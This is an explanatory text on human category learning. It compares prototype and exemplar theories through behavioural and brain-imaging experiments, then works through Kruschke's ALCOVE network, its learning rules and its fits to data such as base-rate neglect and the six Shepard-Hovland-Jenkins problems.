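The first experiment used the small inseparable categories, with three cards in each. After training, people classified six new cards, which Medin and Schaffer had arranged in pairs. Any model that adds up evidence from separate dimensions predicts equal performance within a pair. But one card in each pair closely resembled two members of one category and none of the other, while its partner closely resembled one member of each. In all three pairs, people classified the first card more consistently, as the exemplar model predicts. They did so straight after training, a week later, and in a final test with the training cards laid out in front of them. Memory alone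 can't easily explain the last result, since nobody had to remember anything. It suggests that people compare a new item with individual examples when they can see them, so the effect depends on how they judge similarity as well as on what they store.

The second experiment used the 5-4 structure. For this structure, the exemplar model predicts that card 1212 will be easier than 1112, and no standard prototype model can predict this. During training, people made significantly fewer errors on 1212 than on 1112. Across all nine training cards, the exemplar model's ranking of difficulty correlated 0.99 with the actual ranking, compared with 0.81 for the best additive model.

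The test after training was much less decisive. People classified 1212 correctly 88% of the time and 1112 78% of the time, close to the 92% and 76% in the worked example, but the difference in their confidence-weighted ratings was not statistically significant. Once Medin and Schaffer gave the additive model an extra parameter for memory of the training cards, the two kinds of model ranked the test cards about equally well, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.79. The task was also hard, and only 19 of the 32 volunteers ever got through all nine cards without a mistake. None of the 32 recognised the unseen prototype 1111 as new when it appeared in the test.

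The third experiment repeated the design with schematic faces that varied in eye height, eye separation, nose length and mouth height. People again made fewer errors on the face corresponding to 1212 than on the other face (an average of 4.2 against 5.5), but the difference was significant only among the 14 who mastered the task. Each of those 14 also responded faster to the 1212 face in a later speeded test. On the ordinary test after training, people got both faces right 97% of the time.

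The fourth experiment connected classification with recognition. People were more likely to mistake a new card for an old one if it resembled many training cards. They correctly called a new card "new" 38% of the time when it had two close neighbours among the training cards, and 24% of the time when it had four. This would be expected if people recognise and classify cards by consulting the same memories.

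The experiments are strong evidence against a pure prototype model of how people learn these categories. They are weaker evidence about what people do after training, where a model that combined a prototype with some memory for individual cards did nearly as well as an exemplar model.

### Early learning and larger categories

Exemplar models dominated the field over the next twenty years. In *Prototypes in the Mist*, Smith and Minda (1998) argued that the design of the standard experiments had contributed to this. Most used about four members per category, and members of the same category were hardly more alike than members of different categories. Researchers also trained people for a long time on these few items and analysed only their final performance. Someone who repeatedly sees the same nine confusing items might well give up looking for a category and memorise each item with its label.

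Smith and Minda used larger, clearer categories and followed people from the start of learning. Each category contained seven pronounceable six-letter nonsense words, such as *gafuzi* and *wysero*. Half the participants learned linearly separable categories. The other half learned categories that were not linearly separable, in which one word in each category shared five of its six letters with the other category's prototype. Smith and Minda fitted the prototype and exemplar models to each person separately in blocks of 56 trials, because averaging across people can hide those who use prototypes.

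The table gives each model's average misfit, measured as a sum of squared errors, in the first and last 168 trials. Lower values mean a better fit. The first experiment ran for 392 trials and the second for 560.

| Experiment and categories | Early, prototype | Early, exemplar | Late, prototype | Late, exemplar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, inseparable | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| First, separable | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
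| Second, inseparable | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Second, separable | no reliable difference | no reliable difference | 0.43 | 0.20 |

The prototype model fitted better early in three of the four cases, and the exemplar model fitted better at the end of the longer experiment. The exemplar model's late advantage was largest for the inseparable categories, as expected, because a prototype model cannot classify the odd words correctly. With small and poorly separated categories, the exemplar model fitted better from the beginning. Smith and Minda conclude that people start with prototypes when the categories allow it and move towards memorised exemplars with practice.

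The early gaps are small, so Smith and Minda checked how large they could have been. They simulated 500 people who classified purely by prototype and fitted both models to their responses. The prototype model's average advantage was 0.07, about the same as the 0.065 in the real data from the first experiment.

In 2000, Smith and Minda reanalysed thirty data sets that researchers had collected with the 5-4 structure. They argued that the exemplar model fitted these data better only because it reproduces people's advantage on the items they trained on, and that other models did equally well when they could also remember training items. The thirty data sets, taken as a whole, also did not show the advantage of 1212 over 1112 that Medin and Schaffer had made their main test.

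Defenders of the exemplar model replied that Smith and Minda had used too rigid a version of it. Early in training, people barely tell the items apart, so the sensitivity $c$ is low. When $c$ is small, $e^{-cd}$ is close to $1 - cd$, so an item's total similarity to a category depends almost entirely on its average distance from the members. The exemplar model then behaves much like a prototype model, but the item's total similarities to the two categories are nearly equal, so the choice rule predicts answers close to guessing. The power $\gamma$ in the choice rule can correct this, but Smith and Minda's exemplar model had no $\gamma$.

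Their separable categories show how much $\gamma$ matters. If all six letters get equal weight and $c = 1$, the exemplar model predicts that people will classify the prototype of category A correctly 63% of the time. Setting $\gamma = 4$ raises the prediction to 89% without changing the stored items or their similarities.

This reply works, but an exemplar model with free values of $c$ and $\gamma$ can imitate a prototype model so well that a good fit is weak evidence of what people store. To show that people use exemplars, a researcher then needs a result that a prototype model cannot explain, such as better performance on a new item because it resembles one particular old item.

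### Learning to classify rocks

Robert Nosofsky and his collaborators looked for that result in geology's categories of rocks. These are real categories with typical members and fuzzy boundaries, but few participants know them beforehand, so the experimenters know every example a participant has learned from. *Tests of an exemplar-memory model of classification learning*, the earliest of these papers, by Nosofsky, Sanders and McDaniel, mostly used three training rocks per category and tested people immediately, which left it open to Smith and Minda's complaint.

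Nosofsky, Meagher and Kumar (2020), in *Contrasting Exemplar and Prototype Models in a Natural-Science Category Domain*, aimed to test prototype models under more favorable conditions. Nosofsky and colleagues published a journal article under the same title in 2022. In the 2020 study, 67 participants learned ten kinds of igneous rock from nine photographs of each, over 540 trials. They took a test immediately afterwards, and 58 of them took another a week later.

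The tests contained the training photographs, ordinary new photographs of the same kinds of rock, and altered copies of particular training photographs. To make the copies, the experimenters lightened or darkened the rock, rotated it and trimmed its outline, so that it looked very similar to the original but clearly different from it. On average, all three sorts of item were about equally far from their category's prototype, so a pure prototype model predicts roughly equal accuracy. In both tests, people did best on the training photographs, next best on the altered copies and worst on the ordinary new photographs.

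The middle result, the advantage for altered copies, is the important one because rote memory can't explain it. A prototype theorist can explain the advantage of old items by supposing that people sometimes remember a photograph and its label by rote, and otherwise use the prototype. But an altered copy is a different photograph, so it could benefit only if people generalised from the particular rocks they remembered.

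Nosofsky and colleagues also fitted the models to the probability of each answer for each rock. They placed the rocks in a psychological space with thirteen dimensions. Eight of these, such as lightness, grain size and shininess, came from multidimensional scaling, and the other five, such as the presence of holes, came from direct ratings. The scores below combine misfit with a penalty for extra parameters, so lower scores are better.

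| Model | Immediate test | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Exemplar (GCM) | 39,952 | 46,921 |
| Prototype plus rote memory | 41,090 | 47,350 |
| Prototype | 45,304 | 49,461 |

The exemplar model does better both times, even after a week, when on the older view exemplar memories should have faded and prototypes survived. For two of the ten rocks, basalt and diorite, the altered copies had no advantage, possibly because the ones chosen lay near a boundary with another category. A more serious problem is that the exemplar model underestimated people's accuracy on the ordinary new photographs. These are the most like what people see outside a laboratory, where close copies of a remembered object are uncommon. Adding prototypes to the model did not remove the error, and Nosofsky and colleagues think the more likely cause is that their space lacks some features that people had noticed.

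So people use memories of individual rocks, and prototypes plus rote learning cannot account for how they do it. It is less certain that exemplars explain everything. Nosofsky and colleagues did not test models with several prototypes per category, and Battleday and colleagues, using photographs of familiar things, had found that prototype models fit at least as well as exemplar models.

### Looking for both in the brain

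Prototype and exemplar models often predict the same answers, but brain imaging seemed to offer a way to distinguish them, because they differ on how well an item matches memory. An unseen prototype, for example, should match perfectly if people store prototypes, but only moderately if they store exemplars. Researchers fit each model to a person's answers, use it to calculate how well each test item matches the memories the model assumes, and look for brain regions whose activity rises and falls with that match. They measure activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen.

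In 2013, Michael Mack, Alison Preston and Bradley Love compared the prototype and exemplar models with people's behaviour and brain activity. The two models fitted the behaviour about equally well, but activity in parts of the lateral occipital, prefrontal and parietal cortex matched the exemplar model, and no region matched the prototype model. In 2018, Caitlin Bowman and Dagmar Zeithamova found the opposite, with prototype signals in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (low in the middle of the frontal lobes) and the front of the hippocampus, a structure important for memory.

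The two experiments used different materials and categories, so *Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning* (Bowman, Iwashita and Zeithamova, 2020) used a single task meant to encourage both strategies. People learned two species of cartoon animal, "Febbles" and "Badoons", which differed on eight two-valued features. Every training animal differed from its species' prototype on two features. Participants studied labelled animals without responding, with four short tests along the way and a longer test at the end. The analysis covered 29 people.

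Participants' answers during learning showed signs of both strategies. Accuracy fell steadily with distance from the prototype, but participants classified 83% of the training animals correctly, compared with 77% of new animals at the same distance. The prototype model fit most participants better in the second half of learning and in the final test. Brain scans during learning showed that activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the front of the hippocampus tracked the prototype model, while activity in the lateral parietal cortex and the inferior frontal gyrus tracked the exemplar model. These are largely the same regions found separately in the two earlier studies.

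The exemplar signals were reliably stronger than the prototype signals in the two exemplar regions. During learning, though, the prototype signals were not significantly stronger in either of the supposed prototype regions, so those regions may carry some of both. In the final test, the exemplar signals disappeared, and people no longer did reliably better on the training animals. The referees, whose reports appear alongside Bowman and colleagues' article, had called the exemplar evidence weak and worried that the two models' predictions were too closely correlated to separate. The revised analysis compared the models directly within each region, and the average correlation between their predictions was about 0.3. Bowman and colleagues also had to drop five people for whom the correlation was too high.

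Later studies found both kinds of signal, but in different brain regions. *Functional imaging analyses reveal prototype and exemplar representations* (2022) reports prototype signals in visual and parietal areas and exemplar signals in the hippocampus. It also reports strong evidence against prototype signals in the hippocampus and ventromedial prefrontal cortex, where Bowman and colleagues had found them. *From cognitive abstraction to adaptive behavior* (2026), a study of concept learning in autistic adolescents, searched the whole brain and found prototype signals in the right lateral occipital cortex, the right frontal pole and both inferior parietal lobules. It found exemplar signals only in the cuneus, a visual area at the back of the brain. Parietal cortex has thus shown exemplar signals in two of these studies and prototype signals in two others. The tasks and participants differed,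 but researchers cannot yet tell from the active region which kind of memory a person is using.

A brain region does not have to store a prototype for its activity to follow similarity to one, as MINERVA 2 shows. Bowman and colleagues mention the possibility that the brain first produces prototypes as a by-product of retrieving exemplars and then stores them as separate memories.

### One system or several

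Many researchers now think that people have more than one way to learn categories. One version of this idea is the shift from prototypes to exemplars that Smith and Minda described. Another is COVIS, which Gregory Ashby and colleagues proposed in 1998. It has an explicit system that searches for rules people can put into words and an implicit system that learns boundaries they cannot easily describe. The two systems compete to produce each answer.

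Ashby and colleagues tested COVIS with figures that varied on two dimensions, one of them orientation. The best boundary between the categories was a line with a slope of 0.6, which used both dimensions. The best rule that people could easily state used orientation alone, which gives a flat line. If COVIS's two systems share control, a person's answers should follow a line with a slope between 0 and 0.6. All five participants' lines were flatter than the best one, and Ashby and colleagues argued that the exemplar model predicts no such bias.

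Exemplar theorists replied that an exemplar model can produce the flatter boundary without a verbal rule or a second system. Orientation was the more informative dimension, so people should learn to give it more attention weight. If the boundary runs through the points equally far from the centres of the two categories in the weighted space, its slope is proportional to the weight of the other dimension divided by the weight of orientation. More attention to orientation therefore flattens the line.

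The critics conclude from cases like this that researchers should first see how far a single exemplar system can go, because a theory with several systems has many free parameters and is hard to refute. They do not claim that one system explains the results better than two. They also limit their argument to people who learn perceptual categories from examples and choose their own strategy, and they accept that people can follow a rule when told to.

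That demand is reasonable, but it doesn't make the single system the likelier account, especially when its parameters also change with the task and the person. People differ in which model best fits their responses. In *Successful generalization of conceptual knowledge after training to remember specific events* (2024), 71 participants learned associations between particular animals and scenes, which the experimenters expected to make them rely on exemplars. The prototype model nevertheless fitted 41 of them best and the exemplar model 14. Neither model fitted another 15 better than chance, and both fitted the remaining participant equally well.

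## How Kruschke's exemplar-based network works

The GCM predicts how people classify things once they have learned the categories, but it doesn't explain how they learn to attend to the right dimensions. Researchers choose its attention weights afterwards to fit people's answers. John Kruschke, a psychologist at Indiana University, built a small neural network called ALCOVE ("attention learning covering map") that learns these weights from feedback, one trial at a time. In his paper *ALCOVE*, Kruschke describes the network as combining exemplar memory with error-driven learning, in which a network changes only to the extent that its answers are wrong.

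### From stimulus to answer

ALCOVE has three layers. The first has one input unit for each dimension of the psychological space, and the activity of input unit $m$ is the stimulus's value on dimension $m$, $x_m$. Each dimension also has an attention weight, $\alpha_m$ (the letter $w$ now stands for a different kind of weight).

The middle layer has one hidden unit for each distinct training exemplar, so a card that appears fifty times still has only one unit. Unit $j$ sits at its exemplar's position in the space, $h_j$. Its activity is the exemplar's similarity to the stimulus, calculated as in the GCM:

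$$a_j = \exp\Big(-c\sum_m \alpha_m\,|h_{jm}-x_m|\Big)$$

Every exemplar unit connects to every category unit in the third layer. The strength of the connection from exemplar $j$ to category $k$ is the association weight $w_{kj}$. The category unit adds up what it receives:

$$o_k = \sum_j w_{kj}\,a_j$$

Association weights can be negative, in which case similarity to an exemplar counts as evidence against a category. The sums can then be negative too, so ALCOVE can't just take each category's share of the total, as the GCM does. It first makes every output positive with an exponential:

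$$P(K) = \frac{e^{\phi\,o_K}}{\sum_k e^{\phi\,o_k}}$$

Raising the constant $\phi$ makes the network more likely to answer with the category that has the highest output. If the outputs for A and B are 0.5 and −0.5, the probability of answering "A" is 0.73 when $\phi = 1$ and 0.98 when $\phi = 4$.

For the 5-4 structure, ALCOVE would have four input units, nine exemplar units and two category units. It would learn only four attention weights and eighteen association weights.

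### The two learning rules

After each answer, feedback gives every category unit a target $t_k$, which is +1 for the correct category and −1 for the others. An output that overshoots its target, such as 1.2 for the correct category, counts as having no error. ALCOVE then uses gradient descent to reduce the sum of the squared errors. Phillips (2004), in *Reinforcement Learning of Dimensional Attention for Categorization*, sets out the two resulting rules, which in the present notation are

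$$\Delta w_{kj} = \lambda_w\,(t_k - o_k)\,a_j$$

$$\Delta \alpha_m = -\lambda_\alpha \sum_j \Big[\sum_k (t_k - o_k)\,w_{kj}\Big]\, a_j\, c\,|h_{jm}-x_m|$$

where $\lambda_w$ and $\lambda_\alpha$ are learning rates.

The first rule changes an association weight only if its category unit's output was wrong and its exemplar unit was active. Exemplars far from the stimulus are barely active, so their associations hardly change.

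In the second rule, the part in square brackets is positive if exemplar $j$ pushes the outputs towards their targets and negative if it pushes them away. More attention to dimension $m$ lowers the activity of every exemplar that differs from the stimulus on that dimension. The rule therefore raises attention to a dimension when the exemplars that differ on it are, on balance, pushing the outputs away from their targets, and lowers attention when they are pushing the outputs closer. ALCOVE stops attention weights from going below zero, since negative attention would have no psychological meaning. It does not hold their total constant, although GCM modellers usually make the weights add up to 1.

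ALCOVE has four free parameters that researchers can adjust to fit people's learning: the sensitivity $c$ (Kruschke's "specificity"), the decisiveness $\phi$ and the two learning rates. In *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, Smith and Ell (2015) surveyed what the model can do by running it with 8,960 combinations of these parameters. They varied $c$ between 0.5 and 6.5, $\phi$ between 0.5 and 4.5, and each learning rate between 0 and 0.15.

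The second rule is a form of backpropagation, because the error travels back through the association weights to reach the attention weights. Many researchers doubt that the brain can do this. Kruschke intended ALCOVE as a theory of psychological processes and made no claims about neurons. Phillips tried to make the model more biologically plausible by replacing the attention rule with one based on the brain's dopamine signals.

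### Four stimuli at the corners of a square

Suppose four stimuli sit at the corners of a square with sides of length 1. The two on the left belong to category A and the two on the right to category B, so only the horizontal dimension matters. Let $c = 1$. The table gives the activity of each exemplar unit when the bottom-left stimulus appears, first with equal attention to both dimensions and then with all the attention on the horizontal one.

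| Exemplar | Category | Attention (1, 1) | Attention (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom left | A | 1 | 1 |
| Top left | A | 0.37 | 1 |
| Bottom right | B | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Top right | B | 0.14 | 0.14 |

With equal attention, the stimulus is equally similar to its neighbours in A and B. With attention at (2, 0), the two members of A become indistinguishable, and the neighbour in B becomes much less similar to the stimulus. Anything ALCOVE learns about one member of a category then carries over completely to the other member.

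Attention can't move towards this state on the first trial. If all the association weights start at zero and the bottom-left stimulus comes first, both outputs are zero, so the model guesses, and the errors are +1 for A and −1 for B. With $\lambda_w = 0.1$, the association weights to A immediately rise to 0.1 for the bottom-left exemplar, 0.037 for each of its neighbours and 0.014 for the top-right exemplar, and the weights to B fall by the same amounts. But the attention rule multiplies every error by an association weight, and these weights were all zero when the errors arose, so attention doesn't change on either dimension.

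If the bottom-right stimulus comes next, the model favours A, because the first trial also associated exemplars on the wrong side of the square with A. Attention can now change, and the horizontal weight rises about four times as much as the vertical one. The vertical weight rises even though that dimension is irrelevant, because every exemplar has a positive association with A at this point, so more attention to either dimension weakens the wrong answer.

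The vertical attention weight falls once the association weights have the right signs. Suppose each exemplar has a weight of 0.5 to its own category and −0.5 to the other, and the bottom-left stimulus appears again. The two exemplars that differ from it horizontally both belong to B and support the wrong category, so horizontal attention rises by $0.29\,\lambda_\alpha$. Of the two that differ vertically, the top-left one supports the right category and is more active than the top-right one, which supports the wrong category, so vertical attention falls by $0.13\,\lambda_\alpha$. The other three stimuli cause the same changes, so attention keeps moving in this direction. If it reached (2, 0) while the association weights stayed at 0.5, the output for the correct category would double from 0.43 to 0.86. With $\phi = 2$, accuracy would rise from 85% to 97%.

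Kruschke notes that ALCOVE at first mainly builds up associations, which then give it a basis for shifting attention.

### What attention cannot do

The edible and poisonous mushrooms also form a square, but with each category at two opposite corners. Each exemplar's two neighbours belong to the other category, so they push the output toward the wrong category. With association weights of 0.5 and −0.5 as before, attention to both dimensions rises by the same amount, $0.19\,\lambda_\alpha$. The model can't ignore either dimension, so it makes all four exemplars less similar to one another. It can still learn the categories because each mushroom has its own unit with its own association weights, but these weights must be larger than for the left and right categories. With attention at (1, 1), an output of exactly 1 for the correct category requires association weights of about 2.5 for the mushrooms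 and 1.16 for the left and right categories.

A diagonal boundary causes a different problem, because attention weights can stretch or shrink the space only along the dimensions that the input units represent. Suppose one step goes up and to the right and another goes down and to the right, each covering one unit on both dimensions. Both steps have length $\alpha_1 + \alpha_2$, so no setting of the weights can stretch one diagonal more than the other. Kruschke built in this limit deliberately, because people also find diagonal boundaries harder to learn.

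ALCOVE also applies the same set of attention weights to every stimulus at any given time, so it can't learn to attend to colour for large mushrooms and shape for small ones. Its attention shifts gradually. *Models of Attentional Learning* (Kruschke, 2009) describes a successor, RASHNL ("rapid attention shifts and learning"), that makes a quick and possibly large shift as soon as feedback arrives. It then adjusts its associations and learns some of the shift for future trials. EXIT, another of Kruschke's models, can learn a different allocation of attention for each stimulus.

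### Two parents

ALCOVE takes its exemplars and its measure of similarity from the GCM. If a researcher fixed every association weight at 1 for the exemplar's own category and 0 for the others, each output would equal the GCM's summed similarity. ALCOVE would still differ from the GCM in its exponential choice rule, but not every version of ALCOVE uses that rule. In *Comparing modes of rule-based classification learning*, Nosofsky, Gluck and colleagues (1994) instead add a constant $b$ to every output and then take each category's share of the total. While the outputs are still small, the constant makes up most of each sum, so the answers stay close to guessing. With $b = 0$ and the fixed association weights, this version is the GCM.

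Unlike the usual exemplar models, which learn only by adding memories, ALCOVE learns from its errors. Nosofsky, Kruschke and McKinley point out that the context model strengthens an exemplar by the same amount every time it appears, even if the model already classifies it correctly. ALCOVE changes its association weights less as its error shrinks. If an exemplar is too far from the others for them to matter, and $\lambda_w = 0.1$, its first appearance adds 0.1 to the association weight and its tenth adds about 0.04. An exemplar's association weight therefore depends both on how often it has appeared and on how much neighbouring exemplars already contribute to the correct response.

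The error-driven part comes from a network that Mark Gluck and Gordon Bower published in 1988. Each two-valued dimension has an input unit for each value, and these units connect directly to the category units, with no hidden layer. The association weights start at zero and follow ALCOVE's first learning rule, with input unit activity in place of exemplar activity. This network can't learn the mushroom categories because its outputs are weighted sums of separate features. Kruschke added exemplar units, attention weights and dimensions that can take any value to this network.

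Gluck and Bower also proposed a version that can handle combinations. It has an input unit for every feature and every combination of features. For stimuli with three two-valued dimensions, that makes 26 units, and each stimulus activates seven of them. Two stimuli share all seven active units if they are identical, three if they match on two dimensions, one if they match on one, and none if they match on none. Similarity falls steeply with each mismatch, much as it does in ALCOVE. But as Nosofsky, Gluck and colleagues explain, nothing in this network represents that black and white are values of the same dimension while black and large are not, so it cannot attend to colour as a whole. They built an extended version in which all the units for a dimension, or for a combination of dimensions, share an adjustable learning rate, so that the network can learn which dimensions matter.

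### Other networks with hidden layers

A radial basis function network is one whose hidden units each respond most strongly at a particular point in the input space and less with distance from it. ALCOVE is closely related. Kruschke's general formula allows different measures of distance and different similarity gradients:

$$a_j = \exp\Big[-c\Big(\sum_m \alpha_m\,|h_{jm}-x_m|^r\Big)^{q/r}\Big]$$

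The city-block version has $r = q = 1$. With $r = q = 2$, each unit's response becomes a Gaussian hill, as in a common kind of radial basis function network. The hill is round if the attention weights are equal, but unequal weights stretch it into an ellipse, so the response no longer depends on distance alone. This is presumably why Kruschke calls ALCOVE a "(non-)radial" basis function network.

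An ALCOVE hidden unit responds only in the neighbourhood of one point, whereas a hidden unit in a standard backpropagation network applies an S-shaped function to its weighted sum, so it responds strongly to everything well to one side of a boundary, however far away. Training can also turn the standard unit's boundary in any direction. Kruschke (1991) explains in *Dimensional Attention Learning in Models of Human Categorization* that the unit's incoming weights can line up with a diagonal as easily as with one of the original dimensions, so the network doesn't favour the dimensions that people use.

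For that study, Kruschke gave both networks two input units, eight hidden units and two output units. ALCOVE had 18 numbers to learn, made up of two attention weights and 16 association weights. The backpropagation network had 40, including 24 that determined what its hidden units responded to. Those 24 started at random values, and Kruschke averaged the network's predictions over 200 different starts.

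ALCOVE's final step has the same form as a deep classifier's. Both compute a weighted sum of hidden activities for each category, then use exponentials to turn the sums into probabilities. Gradient descent shapes the features in every layer of a deep classifier, but it can change ALCOVE's hidden layer only by stretching or shrinking the input dimensions.

### What the modeller supplies

ALCOVE's hidden units don't have to be exemplars. In the version that gave the model its name, the modeller scatters many units at random over the whole psychological space to form a "covering map". The equations and learning rules stay the same. An R implementation, documented under the title *ALCOVE*, offers both versions and by default places the units at the distinct training items. Kruschke reports that both versions work well for some human data but that the exemplar version has advantages. He adds that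 a standard backpropagation network behaves much like the covering map if it has adjustable attention on its inputs and fixed weights into its hidden layer.

In both versions, the modeller decides where the hidden units go. Kruschke built exemplars into ALCOVE's hidden layer, rather than leaving the network to learn that representation, because the GCM had already done well at explaining human classification.

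The dimensions also come from outside the network. In the 1991 study, the stimuli were eight rectangles of various heights, each with a vertical line at one of four positions inside it. Before modelling any learning, Kruschke had fifty people rate how similar the rectangles were, which gave 400 ratings for every pair. Multidimensional scaling turned these into coordinates that explained over 98% of the variance in the ratings. The four heights were equally spaced on the screen, but their coordinates in the psychological space were −1.52, −0.52, 0.44 and 1.60. ALCOVE's input units receive values of this kind. The network can learn to give height more weight than position, but it can't extract these dimensions from an image.

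An exemplar that the modeller has included still has no effect on the network's answers if all its association weights are zero. In the covering-map version, the units don't have to match any training items, but every answer depends on those items through the weights they changed.

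## What ALCOVE's successes show

Psychologists who report that ALCOVE performs well mean that it learns categories at about the same pace as people and makes similar mistakes. Kruschke intended it to model "human, perhaps non-optimal, performance". A network that mastered every category problem within a few trials would be a better classifier than ALCOVE, but a worse model of students who need more than a hundred trials.

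Researchers usually measure how well a model matches the data by the sum of its squared errors. They set the model's free parameters to minimize this sum, so a low value alone is weak evidence for the model. The evidence is stronger when rival models with as many free parameters fit the same data worse, or when the model predicts an odd result that its rivals rule out.

### A rare disease and a misleading symptom

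Gluck and Bower (1988), in *From Conditioning to Category Learning*, found an odd result of this kind when people learned to diagnose hypothetical patients. Of every 100 patients, 25 had a rare disease and 75 a common one. One symptom occurred in 60% of the patients with the rare disease and 20% of those with the common one, which is 15 patients in each group. A patient known only to have this symptom was therefore equally likely to have either disease. But people tended to judge the rare disease more likely. Psychologists call this failure to give enough weight to how common each disease is base-rate neglect.

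Nosofsky and colleagues repeated the experiment in 1992 with 144 students, who diagnosed 240 patients as having "burlosis" or "midrosis" from four symptoms, such as a runny or stuffy nose. Afterwards, 84 of them chose a disease for every possible combination of one to four symptoms. Given the critical symptom alone, they chose the rare disease 75% of the time. The other 60 estimated probabilities instead, and their average for the rare disease given that symptom was 0.56, only marginally above one half.

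The students had not simply forgotten the base rates, because they chose the rare disease only 12% of the time when a chart showed no symptoms. A general bias towards the rare disease doesn't explain the result either. For two other symptoms, the true probabilities of the rare disease were 14% and 10%, but students chose it 4% of the time for the first and 21% for the second. A bias would raise both figures without reversing their order.

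The context model cannot produce base-rate neglect. If $s$ is the similarity for a mismatch on the critical symptom, the model predicts

$$P(\text{rare} \mid \text{symptom}) = \frac{0.15 + 0.10\,s}{0.30 + 0.70\,s}$$

This is 0.50 when $s = 0$, 0.39 when $s = 0.2$ and 0.25 when $s = 1$, so it never rises above one half.

ALCOVE can produce it, and Nosofsky and colleagues use a simplified case with two symptoms to explain how.

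| Patient has | Rare disease | Common disease |
|---|---|---|
| Both symptoms | 10 | 1 |
| Only the first | 5 | 14 |
| Only the second | 5 | 14 |
| Neither | 5 | 50 |

The first symptom occurs in 15 patients with each disease. Patients with neither symptom are so numerous that their exemplar unit soon acquires a strong association with the common disease. A patient with only the first symptom partly activates that unit, so the network already favours the common disease and has little error to correct. The unit for "only the first" therefore acquires just a weak association. The unit for "both" must acquire a strong association with the rare disease, because neighbouring units favour the common one. When the first symptom then appears with no information about the second, it fully activates the units for "both" and "only the first", and the strong association outweighs the weak one.

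With a separate attention weight for each dimension, ALCOVE correctly predicted that students would choose the rare disease more than half the time for the critical symptom, but its figure of 59% was well below the actual 75%. Gluck and Bower's own network, which has no exemplar units, fitted the full set of test answers about as well as ALCOVE did. The experiment is therefore evidence for error-driven learning, but it doesn't show that people store exemplars.

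### The 5-4 structure again

The second experiment in the 1992 study tested the exemplar part of ALCOVE. Forty students learned the 5-4 structure with geometric forms in four blocks of 63 trials. After each block, they classified all sixteen possible forms.

Gluck and Bower's network is mathematically equivalent to a prototype model in which similarities multiply, so it makes two firm predictions here. Students should put the unseen prototype 1111 in category A at least as often as any other form, and they should do better on 1112 than on 1212. Both predictions failed. Averaged over the four tests, students got 1212 right 92% of the time and 1112 right 84% of the time. They put the prototype in A 83% of the time, compared with an average of 87% for the five training members of A. The advantage of 1212 held throughout training and was statistically reliable, although Smith and Minda did not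 find it across their thirty data sets taken together.

The table gives the misfits for the test answers in both experiments. Each model had three free parameters. The two columns cover different numbers of answers, so figures can be compared only within a column.

| Model | Disease experiment | 5-4 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Gluck and Bower's network | 0.488 | 1.575 |
| Exemplar model | 0.669 | 0.350 |
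| ALCOVE | 0.530 | 0.394 |

ALCOVE comes second in both columns, but Nosofsky and colleagues consider it the most promising of the three models because each of the other two fails badly somewhere. The exemplar model can't explain base-rate neglect, and Gluck and Bower's network gets the order of the 5-4 items wrong. ALCOVE accounts for both results, though it fits the second experiment slightly worse than the exemplar model does.

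Nosofsky and colleagues also helped that exemplar model by adding background noise, which keeps early answers close to guessing, and by letting the similarity between different forms fall steadily with practice in the second experiment. They turned off attention learning, one of ALCOVE's main features, by setting its learning rate to zero so that all the models would have the same number of parameters. Learned attention therefore did not contribute to ALCOVE's success in this study.

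Networks without exemplar units can also fit the 5-4 data. Gluck and Bower's larger network, which has a unit for every combination of features, had a misfit of 0.593. When Nosofsky and colleagues gave it separate learning rates for single features, pairs, triples and complete items, the misfit dropped to 0.342, slightly below that of the exemplar model. With these rates, almost all the learning took place on the triples and complete items. Fitting the data seems to require some memory for particular combinations of features, which several kinds of unit can provide.

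### Six problems with three dimensions

The best evidence for ALCOVE's attention learning comes from six problems that Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins devised in 1961. Each problem divides eight items into two categories of four. The items vary in shape, colour and size, with two values on each dimension. There are six ways to divide them, not counting divisions that differ only by swapping or relabelling the dimensions.

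The original study of the six problems had six participants. In 1994 Nosofsky and colleagues repeated it with 120 students. Each student learned two problems, so 40 students learned each problem. They continued until they completed four consecutive runs of eight trials without an error or reached 400 trials. The table gives an example of each type and the average number of trials students needed. As a worked example, the last column gives the average accuracy that the exemplar model predicts after training if every mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.2 and all three dimensions get equal attention.

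| Type | Example of the rule | Trials needed | Exemplar model, equal attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Squares against triangles | 44.0 | 83% |
| II | Black squares and white triangles against the rest | 85.4 | 72% |
| III | Large items go by shape, small ones by colour | 121.6 | 78% |
| IV | At least two of: square, black, large | 127.0 | 79% |
| V | Squares against triangles, but one of each swaps sides | 133.8 | 73% |
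| VI | An odd number of: square, black, large | over 190 | 65% |

Students found Type I easiest and Type VI hardest. They made reliably fewer errors on Type II than on Types III, IV and V, which did not differ reliably from one another. Type II is the mushroom problem with an irrelevant dimension added.

With equal attention to all three dimensions, the exemplar model predicts that Type II will be harder than Types III, IV and V. Ignoring size and dividing the same total attention between shape and colour can correct this, raising predicted accuracy on Type II from 72% to 85%. Type IV can't benefit in this way because all three dimensions matter equally, and ignoring one would reduce accuracy to about 71%.

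ALCOVE learns to make these shifts. Nosofsky and colleagues fitted it to the error rates in the first sixteen blocks of all six problems, using one set of four parameter values, and it explained 95.5% of the variance. Anderson's rational model explained 86.8%, and Gluck and Bower's network with units for feature combinations explained 87.5%. An extended version of that network, which can learn which dimensions matter, explained 84.5%. The extended network predicted too small an advantage for Type II because it used every informative feature and combination at once, while people seem to concentrate on a few.

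Nosofsky and colleagues also ran ALCOVE with its attention learning switched off. It then explained only 85.3% of the variance and predicted that Type II would be harder than Types III and IV. This comparison is more informative than the one with other models because it changes only one component, and without that component ALCOVE no longer reproduces the human order of difficulty. The data were averages over students, so they don't show that each student shifted attention gradually, as ALCOVE does.

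If attention makes Type II easy, Type II should be hard when people can't attend to one dimension at a time. Nosofsky and Thomas Palmeri tested this in 1996 with colours that varied in hue, brightness and saturation, which people find difficult to separate. Type II was harder than Types III and IV, as the exemplar model predicts when attention stays spread over all three dimensions.

### Where standard backpropagation fell short

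Kruschke (1993), in *Human Category Learning*, compared ALCOVE with a standard backpropagation network on new data from people. He reports that ALCOVE avoided three problems of the standard network, which did not attend selectively to dimensions as people do, abruptly lost old knowledge when it learned new items, and could be too sensitive to linear boundaries.

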